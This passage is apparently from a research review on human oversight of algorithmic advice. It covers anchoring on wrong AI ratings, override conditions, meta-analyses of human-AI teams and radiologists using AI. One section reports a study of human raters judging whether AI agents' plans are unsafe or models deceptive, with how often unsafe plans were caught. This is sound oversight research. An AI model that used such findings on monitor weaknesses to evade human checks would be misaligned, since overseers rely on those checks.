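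The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements to make the right verdict obvious, and asked participants for their own estimates of the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI wrongly indicated guilt, the average estimate was 28 among people who had seen the AI's rating and 18 among those who had not. When the AI wrongly indicated innocence, the averages were 71 with the rating and 80 without it. Correct ratings moved estimates only two to four points in the right direction.

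Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice may help less than it seems to, while wrong advice does serious damage. The easy cases probably explain much of this imbalance. If five witnesses have already made the verdict obvious, a correct rating adds almost nothing, and only a wrong one can do much to change anyone's mind. Correct advice could help much more in a difficult case.

The order again made no detectable difference to the answers people gave after seeing the rating. In the AI-first group, 24% accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings, compared with 21% in the judge-first group, and about 30% of each group corrected all three. Agudo and colleagues say that the wrong ratings made the judge-first group's answers worse, as in the first experiment. The second experiment can't confirm this, because participants gave their first answers on the 100-point scale and their later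 ones as high, medium or low. Someone who first answered 35 and then chose "medium" may not have changed her mind.

Both experiments isolate the effect of seeing a wrong rating, since chance alone determined who saw it before judging. But they don't show that anchoring caused the effect. Participants may simply have been persuaded, because they could reasonably have thought the AI had noticed something they had missed. An experimenter could test this by showing some people a rating they know is random. If it still influenced them, persuasion could not be the reason.

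The participants were also lay people with no stake in the outcome. Agudo and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. Andrés Pueyo describes an experiment, RiskEval, that casts some doubt on that similarity. In it, 132 people, about half of them professionals, predicted outcomes for 12 hypothetical prisoners and could revise each prediction after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Both groups moved towards the estimate, and most participants became more accurate, but the professionals predicted better than the lay people throughout.

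### Judging first as a safeguard

Other researchers have tested making people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. They call this a "cognitive forcing function" because it is supposed to make people think the case through. The results conflict. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who judged first followed the AI's wrong answers less often when looking for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Spillner and colleagues cite a study of veterinary radiologists who agreed with an AI less often when they had judged first. But in Spillner and colleagues' own experiment on students at risk of dropping out, people who judged first accepted more of the AI's wrong answers (p = 0.001).

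Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion. Or participants may have come to trust the AI because they noticed how often it agreed with them. However, the finding depends on only four cases, because everyone saw the same 15 students and the AI was wrong about the same four. Participants might have spotted wrong answers about other students more easily.

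Whether more agreement helps depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is right more often. In Green and Chen's experiments, the algorithm predicted better than people did, and the groups that matched its predictions more often scored better. A procedure that moved people's predictions closer to the algorithm's would therefore tend to improve their accuracy, even if they also accepted more of its errors. This may be why judging first produced the best results there but increased overreliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, where people were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's answer and so had less to gain from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

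Half of Spillner and colleagues' participants also saw an explanation with each recommendation, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted wrong answers. Each explanation highlighted the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. It therefore gave people an argument for the AI's answer but little help in finding its mistakes. Green and Chen's explanations listed the facts that had raised or lowered the risk score, but they did not make people more accurate than showing the score alone.

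Explanations raised participants' reported trust in the AI when they made their own judgment before seeing its recommendation, but lowered it when they saw the recommendation immediately. Among those who judged first, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the recommendation immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. A designer who tests explanations with one procedure can't assume they will have the same effect with another.

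### Pre-filled answers

Many systems fill in the algorithm's answer before the reviewer sees the form, so the reviewer only has to act if they disagree. Green and Chen tested whether this pre-filling has an effect beyond that of showing the score. One group saw a risk score and chose an answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Another group saw the same score with the matching answer already selected. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, everyone who could adjust the estimates started from a pre-filled answer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pre-filling.

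Green and Chen's participants could change the answer with one click. Some courts require judges to write down a reason if they depart from a risk score, and staff who use RisCanvi need a colleague's approval to do so. A pre-filled answer may have much more influence when changing it takes that much work.

### Less checking, rare errors and workload

A reviewer who expects the algorithm to be right may read the file less carefully, a shortcut described in older research on automation. This is hard to establish from decisions alone, because someone who reads everything and is then persuaded by the recommendation makes the same decision as someone who accepts it without reading. In an experiment on electronic prescribing that Agudo and colleagues cite, wrong warnings increased prescribing errors by 56.9%, but we can't tell from that figure what the prescribers had read. In Agudo and colleagues'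 own experiments, participants saw the witness statements before the AI's rating, so the harm can't have come from skipping the statements because of the rating. To isolate the effect of less careful reading, experimenters need to record which evidence people open and for how long, with and without a recommendation.

Checking is also less rewarding when errors are rare. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the algorithm is wrong in one case out of three, a reviewer finds an error for every half hour of work. If it is wrong in one case out of a thousand, she works for about 167 hours per error, and her attention will probably slip at times. Agudo and colleagues' AI was wrong in a third of cases and Spillner and colleagues' in 4 out of 15. Neither team varied the error rate, so their results are a poor guide to how people supervise a system that is rarely wrong.

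A heavy workload could make reviewers follow recommendations more often or less often. An official with 200 recommendations to approve by the evening will probably approve most of them, because approving is quickest. A nurse who receives 200 alarms may start to ignore them, because each one demands action. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) includes the second effect, where workload reduces deference, in a mathematical model of a judge who receives risk scores. When the score conflicts with the judge's own view, the judge follows the score with a certain probability. In one version of the model, this probability falls as the algorithm labels more defendants high risk, because the judge can respond to only so many. In another, it falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more mistakes. In a third, it rises as the judge sees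 scores for a larger share of cases.

Raji and Liu draw on psychology and on reports from practice, such as clinicians who tired of sepsis alerts after a few bad predictions. But the relationships in the model are assumptions about how workload and errors could affect deference. An experimenter would still have to vary each factor to measure its effect.

### Whether people can tell when to defer

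A reviewer who knows when the algorithm is more reliable than she is could avoid relying on it too much or too little. Green and Chen tested whether people know this. They had 1,156 online workers predict what defendants would do before trial and 732 predict whether borrowers would default. Each worker made 40 predictions and earned a bonus based on their accuracy. At the end, the workers rated their confidence in their own decisions, and those who had seen the algorithm's risk score also rated its accuracy.

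People who rated themselves more confident in their decisions did not predict better in any of the groups that saw the score, and in two of the loan groups they predicted worse. People also did not rate the algorithm higher when it had done better on their 40 cases, and in three of the ten combinations of task and presentation they rated it significantly lower.

Most participants had little chance to rate their own accuracy or the algorithm's correctly. The algorithm was the same for everyone, so its accuracy varied only with the sample of cases, and only one group in each task learned how any case had turned out. Many real reviewers are in a similar position. But the group that learned the outcome after every prediction was no better at either rating.

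Green and Chen also examined whether people relied more on the algorithm's better predictions. They scored each prediction as

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant or borrower broke the terms and 0 otherwise. Only one group relied more on the algorithm when its predictions scored higher, namely the people who saw explanations in the loan task.

This is a harsh test because, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people probably could not tell which predictions would turn out badly. Suppose the algorithm gives ten similar defendants a risk of 30%, and exactly three of them break the terms. The estimate matches the group's outcome exactly, yet it scores 0.91 for the seven who complied and only 0.51 for the other three. Finding no relationship between reliance and score is therefore weak evidence that people used the algorithm badly. The pretrial results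 are more worrying, because in three of the five groups people relied significantly less on the algorithm when its predictions scored higher, and unpredictable outcomes alone should not produce that pattern.

### How reliance changes with repeated exposure

Most experiments last less than an hour, while a prison psychologist or a loan officer may use the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 considered that people may change as they use it. They also define separate effects that such a trial should measure.

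Suppose that doctors who have never used an AI miss 10 tumours in every 100. Doctors using it for the first time miss 6, doctors who have used it for a year miss 9, and doctors who lose it after a year miss 13. The immediate effect of the AI is 4 fewer missed tumours. The habituation effect, which is the change that comes from having used the AI before, is 3 more. Together they give an overall effect of 1 fewer after a year. Doctors who have lost the AI miss 3 more tumours than doctors who never had it, so their own skills have declined. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect. A trial that reported only the overall effect would make the AI look nearly useless, although in this example it helps considerably until doctors get used to it.

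A common type of trial can't separate these effects, because it gives the same person advice on some cases and withholds it on others. What she learns from the advice may then affect the decisions she makes without it. Raji and Liu discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. They suggest that a judge in this position might ignore the scores to treat all defendants consistently, so the trial could underestimate the effect of using them in every case. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the algorithm throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. In their simulations, this design removed the bias but made the estimates less precise.

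Evidence from real users is mixed. Green and Chen cite research on courts in Kentucky and Virginia, where judges relied less on risk scores over time. In their own experiments, participants who made a prediction before seeing the risk score made better initial predictions than people who never saw a score, averaging 0.772 versus 0.750 in the pretrial task and 0.799 versus 0.757 in the loan task. They had probably learned from the scores for earlier cases, which would also explain why their initial predictions in the pretrial task improved over the 40 cases. This looks like a positive skilling effect, though it appeared within a single session and participants had the algorithm throughout.

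Feedback on outcomes had the opposite effect. In the pretrial task, participants in the feedback group matched the algorithm in 42.9% of their first predictions, before they had received any feedback. After they saw how the first case turned out, the rate fell to an average of 26.4%. Many responded to the yes-or-no outcomes by predicting 0% or 100%, as if a 30% risk had been a mistake whenever the defendant complied. The feedback group's average score was 0.751, almost the same as that of people who never saw the algorithm.

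## When human review makes decisions more accurate

A reviewer who can override an algorithm will correct some of its errors but also change some of its right answers to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This is hard when the algorithm is accurate, because there are few errors to correct and the reviewer has many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

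### The override condition

Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no answers and is right with probability a. A reviewer overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one, and overriding a right one always produces an error. So

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × h − a × f

which is positive when

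h / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the algorithm is correct, which are 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 49 at 98%. To improve on the 98% algorithm, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one.

Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Two reviewers each catch 40% of its errors, but one overrides 5% of its right answers and the other overrides 3%.

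| Right answers overridden | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 3% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |

The break-even point is about 4.4%. If the algorithm were right in 980 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who caught 40% of its errors would fix eight, so her review would improve accuracy only if she overrode fewer than eight of the 980 right answers, or about 0.8%.

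Human review makes decisions more accurate only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer who spoiled 45 answers was right in 47% of 85 overrides, and the other reviewer was right in 60% of 67. An organisation can calculate this share from its own records if it learns how the overridden cases turned out.

A reviewer who ignores the recommendation and decides every case herself improves accuracy only if she is more accurate than the algorithm. If she is right 80% of the time, whether or not the algorithm is right, h is 80% and f is 20%, and their ratio of 4 is well below 9. She could still improve the algorithm's decisions by overriding it only when she had unusually good reasons.

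The German savings bank's network was right about seven of ten loans, and so was the reviewed advice, although they disagreed on two. Review must therefore have corrected one of the network's three errors (h = 1/3) and reversed one of its seven correct recommendations (f = 1/7). The ratio of h to f is 7/3, which equals the odds that the network was right.

When a decision has more than two possible answers, h should count only the overrides that reach the right one. Counting this way lowers h from 83% to 39% in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, because many people changed the AI's wrong rating only to "medium".

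Human review can take a lot of time even when it makes decisions more accurate. A reviewer who corrects 40 errors and makes 27 right answers wrong in 1,000 cases adds 13 correct decisions, or one for every 77 cases she reads. At ten minutes a case, each extra correct decision takes her about 13 hours.

### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but an organisation may care much more about some than others. If a bank's algorithm clears a fraudulent payment, the bank loses the money. If it blocks an honest one, a customer has to make a telephone call. Let a missed fraud cost M and a false alarm cost F. Among the payments that the algorithm clears, correcting an error saves M and spoiling a right answer costs F, so review reduces the total cost when

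h / f > a / (1 − a) × F / M

Here a, h and f refer only to cleared payments. For blocked payments the last fraction becomes M/F, because overriding a block risks letting a fraud through.

Suppose the algorithm is right about 980 of 1,000 cleared payments, and a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm. To improve accuracy, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to block a missed fraud as an honest payment. To reduce the total cost of errors, she need only be more than 4.9 times as likely. If she blocks 40% of the missed frauds and 5% of the honest payments, she stops eight frauds and creates 49 false alarms. Accuracy drops from 98% to 93.9%, but the bank saves money because eight frauds cost as much as 80 false alarms. If the algorithm were equally accurate about the payments it blocks, a reviewer would reduce costs only if she were more than 490 times as likely to release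 an honest payment as a fraudulent one. The bank might therefore sensibly let reviewers block more payments but rarely let them release one.

If a missed fraud cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio for cleared payments would fall below 1, and even blocking them at random would save money. The algorithm's threshold would then be wrong for the bank's costs, and the bank could correct it without human reviewers.

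Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including in decisions such as bail if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where an AI is more accurate on average. Many of the experiments they analyzed measured only overall accuracy, which could hide this benefit.

### What 106 experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 synthesis is the broadest test of whether people and AI together beat either one alone. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several groups or used several measures, which gave 370 results in all.

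To combine results measured on different scales, the researchers converted each one to an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (average of human with AI − average of baseline) / standard deviation

The main baseline in each experiment was either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The effect size, g, includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that people with the AI scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

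| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the better of human and AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| With the human alone, all tasks | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

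On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The gain over people alone is probably somewhat exaggerated, because statistical tests suggested that studies finding such a gain were more likely to be published. The tests showed no sign of a similar bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as someone reviewing a loan or a risk score does. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let people supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine content. In most decision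 tasks, the human and the AI each worked out the whole answer, and the human then chose between the two answers.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made an even larger difference. The researchers' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel-review and bird experiments fit this explanation. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, so h had to be more than 2.7 times f for human review to improve accuracy. In the bird experiment, people alone beat the AI, and their review raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In the hotel-review experiment, people alone did worse than the AI, and their overrides lowered its accuracy.

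The experiments being compared differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't establish what caused the difference. The baseline is also slightly too high, because when the human and the AI perform about equally well, the one with the higher score may just have been lucky, and an organisation choosing between them in advance would sometimes pick the wrong one. This could explain part of the overall loss, but hardly a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

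The average is also a poor predictor of the result in any particular use. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence accounted for a significant part of that variation.

### Information the algorithm lacks

A reviewer can meet even a demanding override condition if she knows things the algorithm does not. Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical to a lender's model, and 90 of them will repay. The model recommends lending to all of them and is right in 90 cases. A better model could not improve on this with the same data. But a loan officer who talks to the applicants learns that 12 are about to lose their jobs. Eight of those 12 will default, so by refusing all 12 she corrects eight errors and spoils four right answers, which raises accuracy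 to 94%. Her ratio of h (80%) to f (4.4%) is 18, twice what she needs.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers private information of this kind as one explanation for why people still make most high-stakes predictions, even though researchers have known since at least 1954 that simple statistical predictions often beat those of experts. In practice, human judgement is useful if it improves the best algorithm that an organisation can deploy, which may be a modest one if the organisation lacks data or technical staff. This advantage may be temporary. If the loan officer's information comes from a question that every applicant could answer on a form, the lender can add that question and give the answer to the model.

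We can't tell whether an expert has useful private information just by comparing her accuracy with the algorithm's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) considers an expert who sees everything the algorithm sees and more, but who might still be less accurate overall because she uses the shared information badly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes looking within groups of cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart. If the expert's predictions correlate with the outcomes there, she is adding something the algorithm lacks. Of the 12 applicants she doubted in the loan example, eight would default, compared with two of the 88 she trusted.

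This test works when her judgement does not affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, proves that records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and later results are not enough to show whether advisers acted on private information. If an adviser contacts a student whom the algorithm rated as safe and the student graduates, the adviser may have noticed a problem and solved it, or the student might have graduated anyway. The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes of their conversations with students.

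A reviewer's private information is less useful when the algorithm's data already includes most of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI's advice but gives too much weight to what they share because she ignores the overlap. In this model, the person and the AI together can outperform either alone only if the AI is neither too weak nor too strong. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. As the overlap grows, a weak AI starts to do more harm than good, and an AI doesn't have to be as strong to do better without her.

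### The no-free-lunch theorem

A reviewer with private information still has to decide when that information should outweigh the algorithm's answer. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it is not safe to follow whichever is more confident, the reviewer or the algorithm, or to use any similar rule, even if both confidence estimates are perfectly accurate.

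Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which a human and an algorithm each state a probability of yes. Both are calibrated, so, for example, the answer is yes in 75% of the cases to which either one gives a probability of 75%. A fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a decision, and all errors count equally. Nobody knows in advance how the two sets of predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes.

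Under these assumptions, a rule for combining human and AI judgments is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate of the two only if it always follows the same one, except when the other is completely certain. Any other rule will, in some situations, be less accurate than either the human or the AI alone.

An example with 18 loans, built the same way as the proof, shows how this can happen. Each party predicts repayment if it puts the probability above 50%, and the rule follows the party whose probability is further from 50%.

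| Loans | Outcome | Human's probability of repayment | AI's probability of repayment | Human | AI | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Default | 1/3 | 3/4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Repaid | 1/3 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6 | Repaid | 1 | 3/4 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Default | 3/4 | 1/3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Repaid | 1 | 1/3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Repaid | 3/4 | 1 | Right | Right | Right |

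The human and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the human gives eight loans a 3/4 probability of repayment, and six of them are repaid. The human gives another three loans a probability of 1/3, and one is repaid. The human and the AI are each right about 15 loans, but the rule is right about only 14. Averaging their probabilities also gives 14.

The more confident party is wrong about all four loans where one party says 1/3 and the other says 3/4. A lender with records of past loans could notice that this combination always ends in default, refuse those applicants, and be right about all 18 loans. Peng and colleagues argue that successful methods of combining predictions generally rely either on such knowledge or on independent predictions. When a human and an algorithm judge the same case, their predictions may not be independent.

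The exception for certainty suggests a modest role for a reviewer, who would follow the algorithm except when she is sure that it has made an obvious mistake. If her certainty is justified, she never overrides a right answer, so f is zero and any correction is a gain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because she may be right in 95% of all the cases in which she feels that sure, but much less often in the few where the algorithm disagrees.

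The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every situation, but it doesn't show how often a sensible rule fails in practice. The result also depends on how we count errors. If we score probabilities by their squared distance from the outcome, the average of the reviewer's and the AI's probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate of the two. Real reviewers are rarely calibrated, so their task is harder than the one in the theorem.

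### Feedback and learning

Reviewers could learn when to trust an algorithm by seeing how cases turn out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* that most experiments give participants no chance to learn this way. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and found that only ten told participants the right answer during the main task. Participants typically completed about 30 cases in a single session.

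In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, the average g for humans and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence that feedback made a difference was weak overall, but much stronger among experiments in which the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, the average was 0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). They found no evidence that feedback made a difference when the AI gave no explanations. They suggest that explanations draw people's attention to relevant features of a case, and that feedback then lets people learn when the AI uses those features well.

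None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from the tasks researchers chose for experiments with feedback. One study, which used beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied more than a third of the 98 results with feedback. Only three of the ten studies reported how people's use of the AI changed over time.

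In their 2019 experiments, which fall outside the period of the synthesis, Green and Chen compared groups with and without feedback. Feedback did not help in the pretrial task. The findings may conflict because the tasks had different kinds of outcomes. A photograph of a bird has one right label, and a reviewer who learns it can work out what she or the AI missed. Feedback on uncertain events, such as whether a defendant complies with the terms of release, may help only after many cases, or if reviewers see results for groups of similar defendants.

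### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 synthesis were single-task classifiers. Today's general-purpose models can hold a conversation, search for evidence and revise an answer, so people can work with them in more ways. They are also more accurate on many tasks, which raises the required ratio of h to f. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the synthesis showed no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, a sign that results were already changing within the original period.

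The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find experiments and extract their results. By October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people without it, with an average g of 0.53. But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, the combination did worse, with an average g of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

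The old pattern seems to hold despite the change in technology, though the evidence has weaknesses. Fewer than a tenth of the results include the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but as before, the experiments may have differed in other ways.

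*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate the override condition for recent models. The researchers collected answers from 416 online raters to 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. Some raters worked alone, while others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model or worked through a question that Google's Gemini had divided into parts and mostly filled in.

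The table shows what would happen if the human answer always replaced the model's. The values of f, the ratios and the changes follow from the accuracies the researchers report.

| Model | Help for raters | h: right where the model was wrong | f: wrong where the model was right | h/f | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | None | 36.7% | 23.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 | −2.8 points |
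| Sonnet | Three candidate answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | 1.3 | 1.9 | −3.6 points |
| Gemini | None | 36.2% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 1.7 | −1.0 point |
| Gemini | Question divided into parts | 21.8% | 10.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 | +1.1 points |

Both kinds of help made people less likely to get a question wrong where the model was right, but also less likely to get it right where the model was wrong. The ratio of useful corrections to harmful changes fell with the candidate answers and rose with the divided questions. With the divided questions, people's answers were also one point more accurate than Gemini's, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

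The experiment did not isolate the effect of the help. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, and they measured people's answers against the model's separate answer to the whole question, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. They also chose questions that were hard for models, so the ratios needed were low. The one-point gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile if missing an unsafe plan is much worse than rejecting a safe one. Raters recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided questions.

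People may also be able to correct few of the AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points over the model alone. On questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of this gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly.

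Some human-AI teams are more accurate than their best member. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with AI partners to answer questions and got 81.7% right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and the best AI on each team got about three quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers, so people mostly contributed by choosing well between them. A reviewer who sees only one recommendation has no second AI answer to compare it with.

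Reviewers may be more likely to use their own judgement if they don't see the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it displayed its own label, confidence and explanation, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

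## Medicine: clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Many medical trials compare only doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't. When researchers have also tested the AI alone, it has usually scored higher than the doctors using it.

### Trials with and without an AI-alone arm

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care assisted by a language model with usual care, which can show whether the assistance improves care. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven language models with 30 gastroenterologists, each working separately, which can show whether the doctors or the models do better alone. Neither comparison can show what a doctor adds by reviewing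 the AI's answer.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends the first kind of trial, arguing that clinical practice needs to know whether doctors supported by AI outperform doctors working alone, and that this comparison fits regulators' requirements for human oversight. That is reasonable for a hospital that will keep a doctor on every case whatever the results. A hospital still deciding whether to do so also needs an arm in which the AI works alone.

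Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

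Most chest conditions have no definitive test that every patient receives, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who read the same X-rays and histories. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

The researchers scored the AI and the radiologists on the chance that each would give a higher probability of having a condition to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's scored 0.88, so each had some information that the other lacked.

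The radiologists did not achieve this gain when they saw the AI's predictions. Their probability estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average combines cases where the AI improved accuracy with cases where it reduced it. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but made those who would have been confident that nothing was there less accurate.

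### Neglecting the AI and double-counting the X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results by two mistakes, which they separate with a formula for how a radiologist revises her opinion:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × her own log-odds

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Taking their logarithm lets us add pieces of evidence together. A radiologist who used the AI perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI's prediction added to what she already knew. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own view, which the researchers call automation neglect, and if b is larger than d, she gives it too much.

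The second mistake is to treat the AI's whole prediction as new evidence. She and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, so part of the prediction repeats what she has already seen, and she counts that part twice. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect. The model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* assumes a similar mistake.

A radiologist can double-count evidence and underweight the AI at the same time. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist who sees a faint shadow and reads the history puts this patient's risk at 20%. The AI, responding only to the same shadow, gives 40%. She should stay at 20%, because she has already counted the shadow. Someone who knew only the 10% base rate would multiply the odds by six on seeing the AI's prediction, from 1:9 to 2:3. If she does the same to her own odds of 1:4, she ends at 60%. If she double-counts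 the shadow but gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, she ends at about 28%, which is still too high.

Neglect alone could not have made the radiologists in the experiment less accurate when the AI was uncertain. A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts her assessment too little but in the right direction, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the decision improves. Double-counting, however, can make her adjust in the wrong direction.

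Estimating both mistakes required each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays four times, at least two weeks apart to help them forget. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. In the version of the formula that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as entirely new evidence and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own opinion. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although using the prediction correctly would have lowered them. This version of the formula reproduced that pattern, which neglect alone could not do.

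Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reject another possible explanation, that fear of being sued for a missed disease makes radiologists raise their estimates but never lower them.

The evidence that the AI failed to help on average is stronger than the evidence for the two mistakes. The researchers planned their main comparisons in advance, and the average result held under several other definitions of the right diagnosis. They did not plan the tests between versions of the formula in advance, and those tests assume that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything she and the AI both saw in the X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after seeing AI recommendations, in which people also gave the AI too little weight.

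Radiologists might learn to use the predictions better with longer training, which the experiment did not test. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before, and all participants saw 50 examples of this AI's output before starting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists behave as these did, either the AI alone or a radiologist without AI should usually decide the case, and a radiologist using the AI should rarely do so.

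### Diagnosis and treatment with language models

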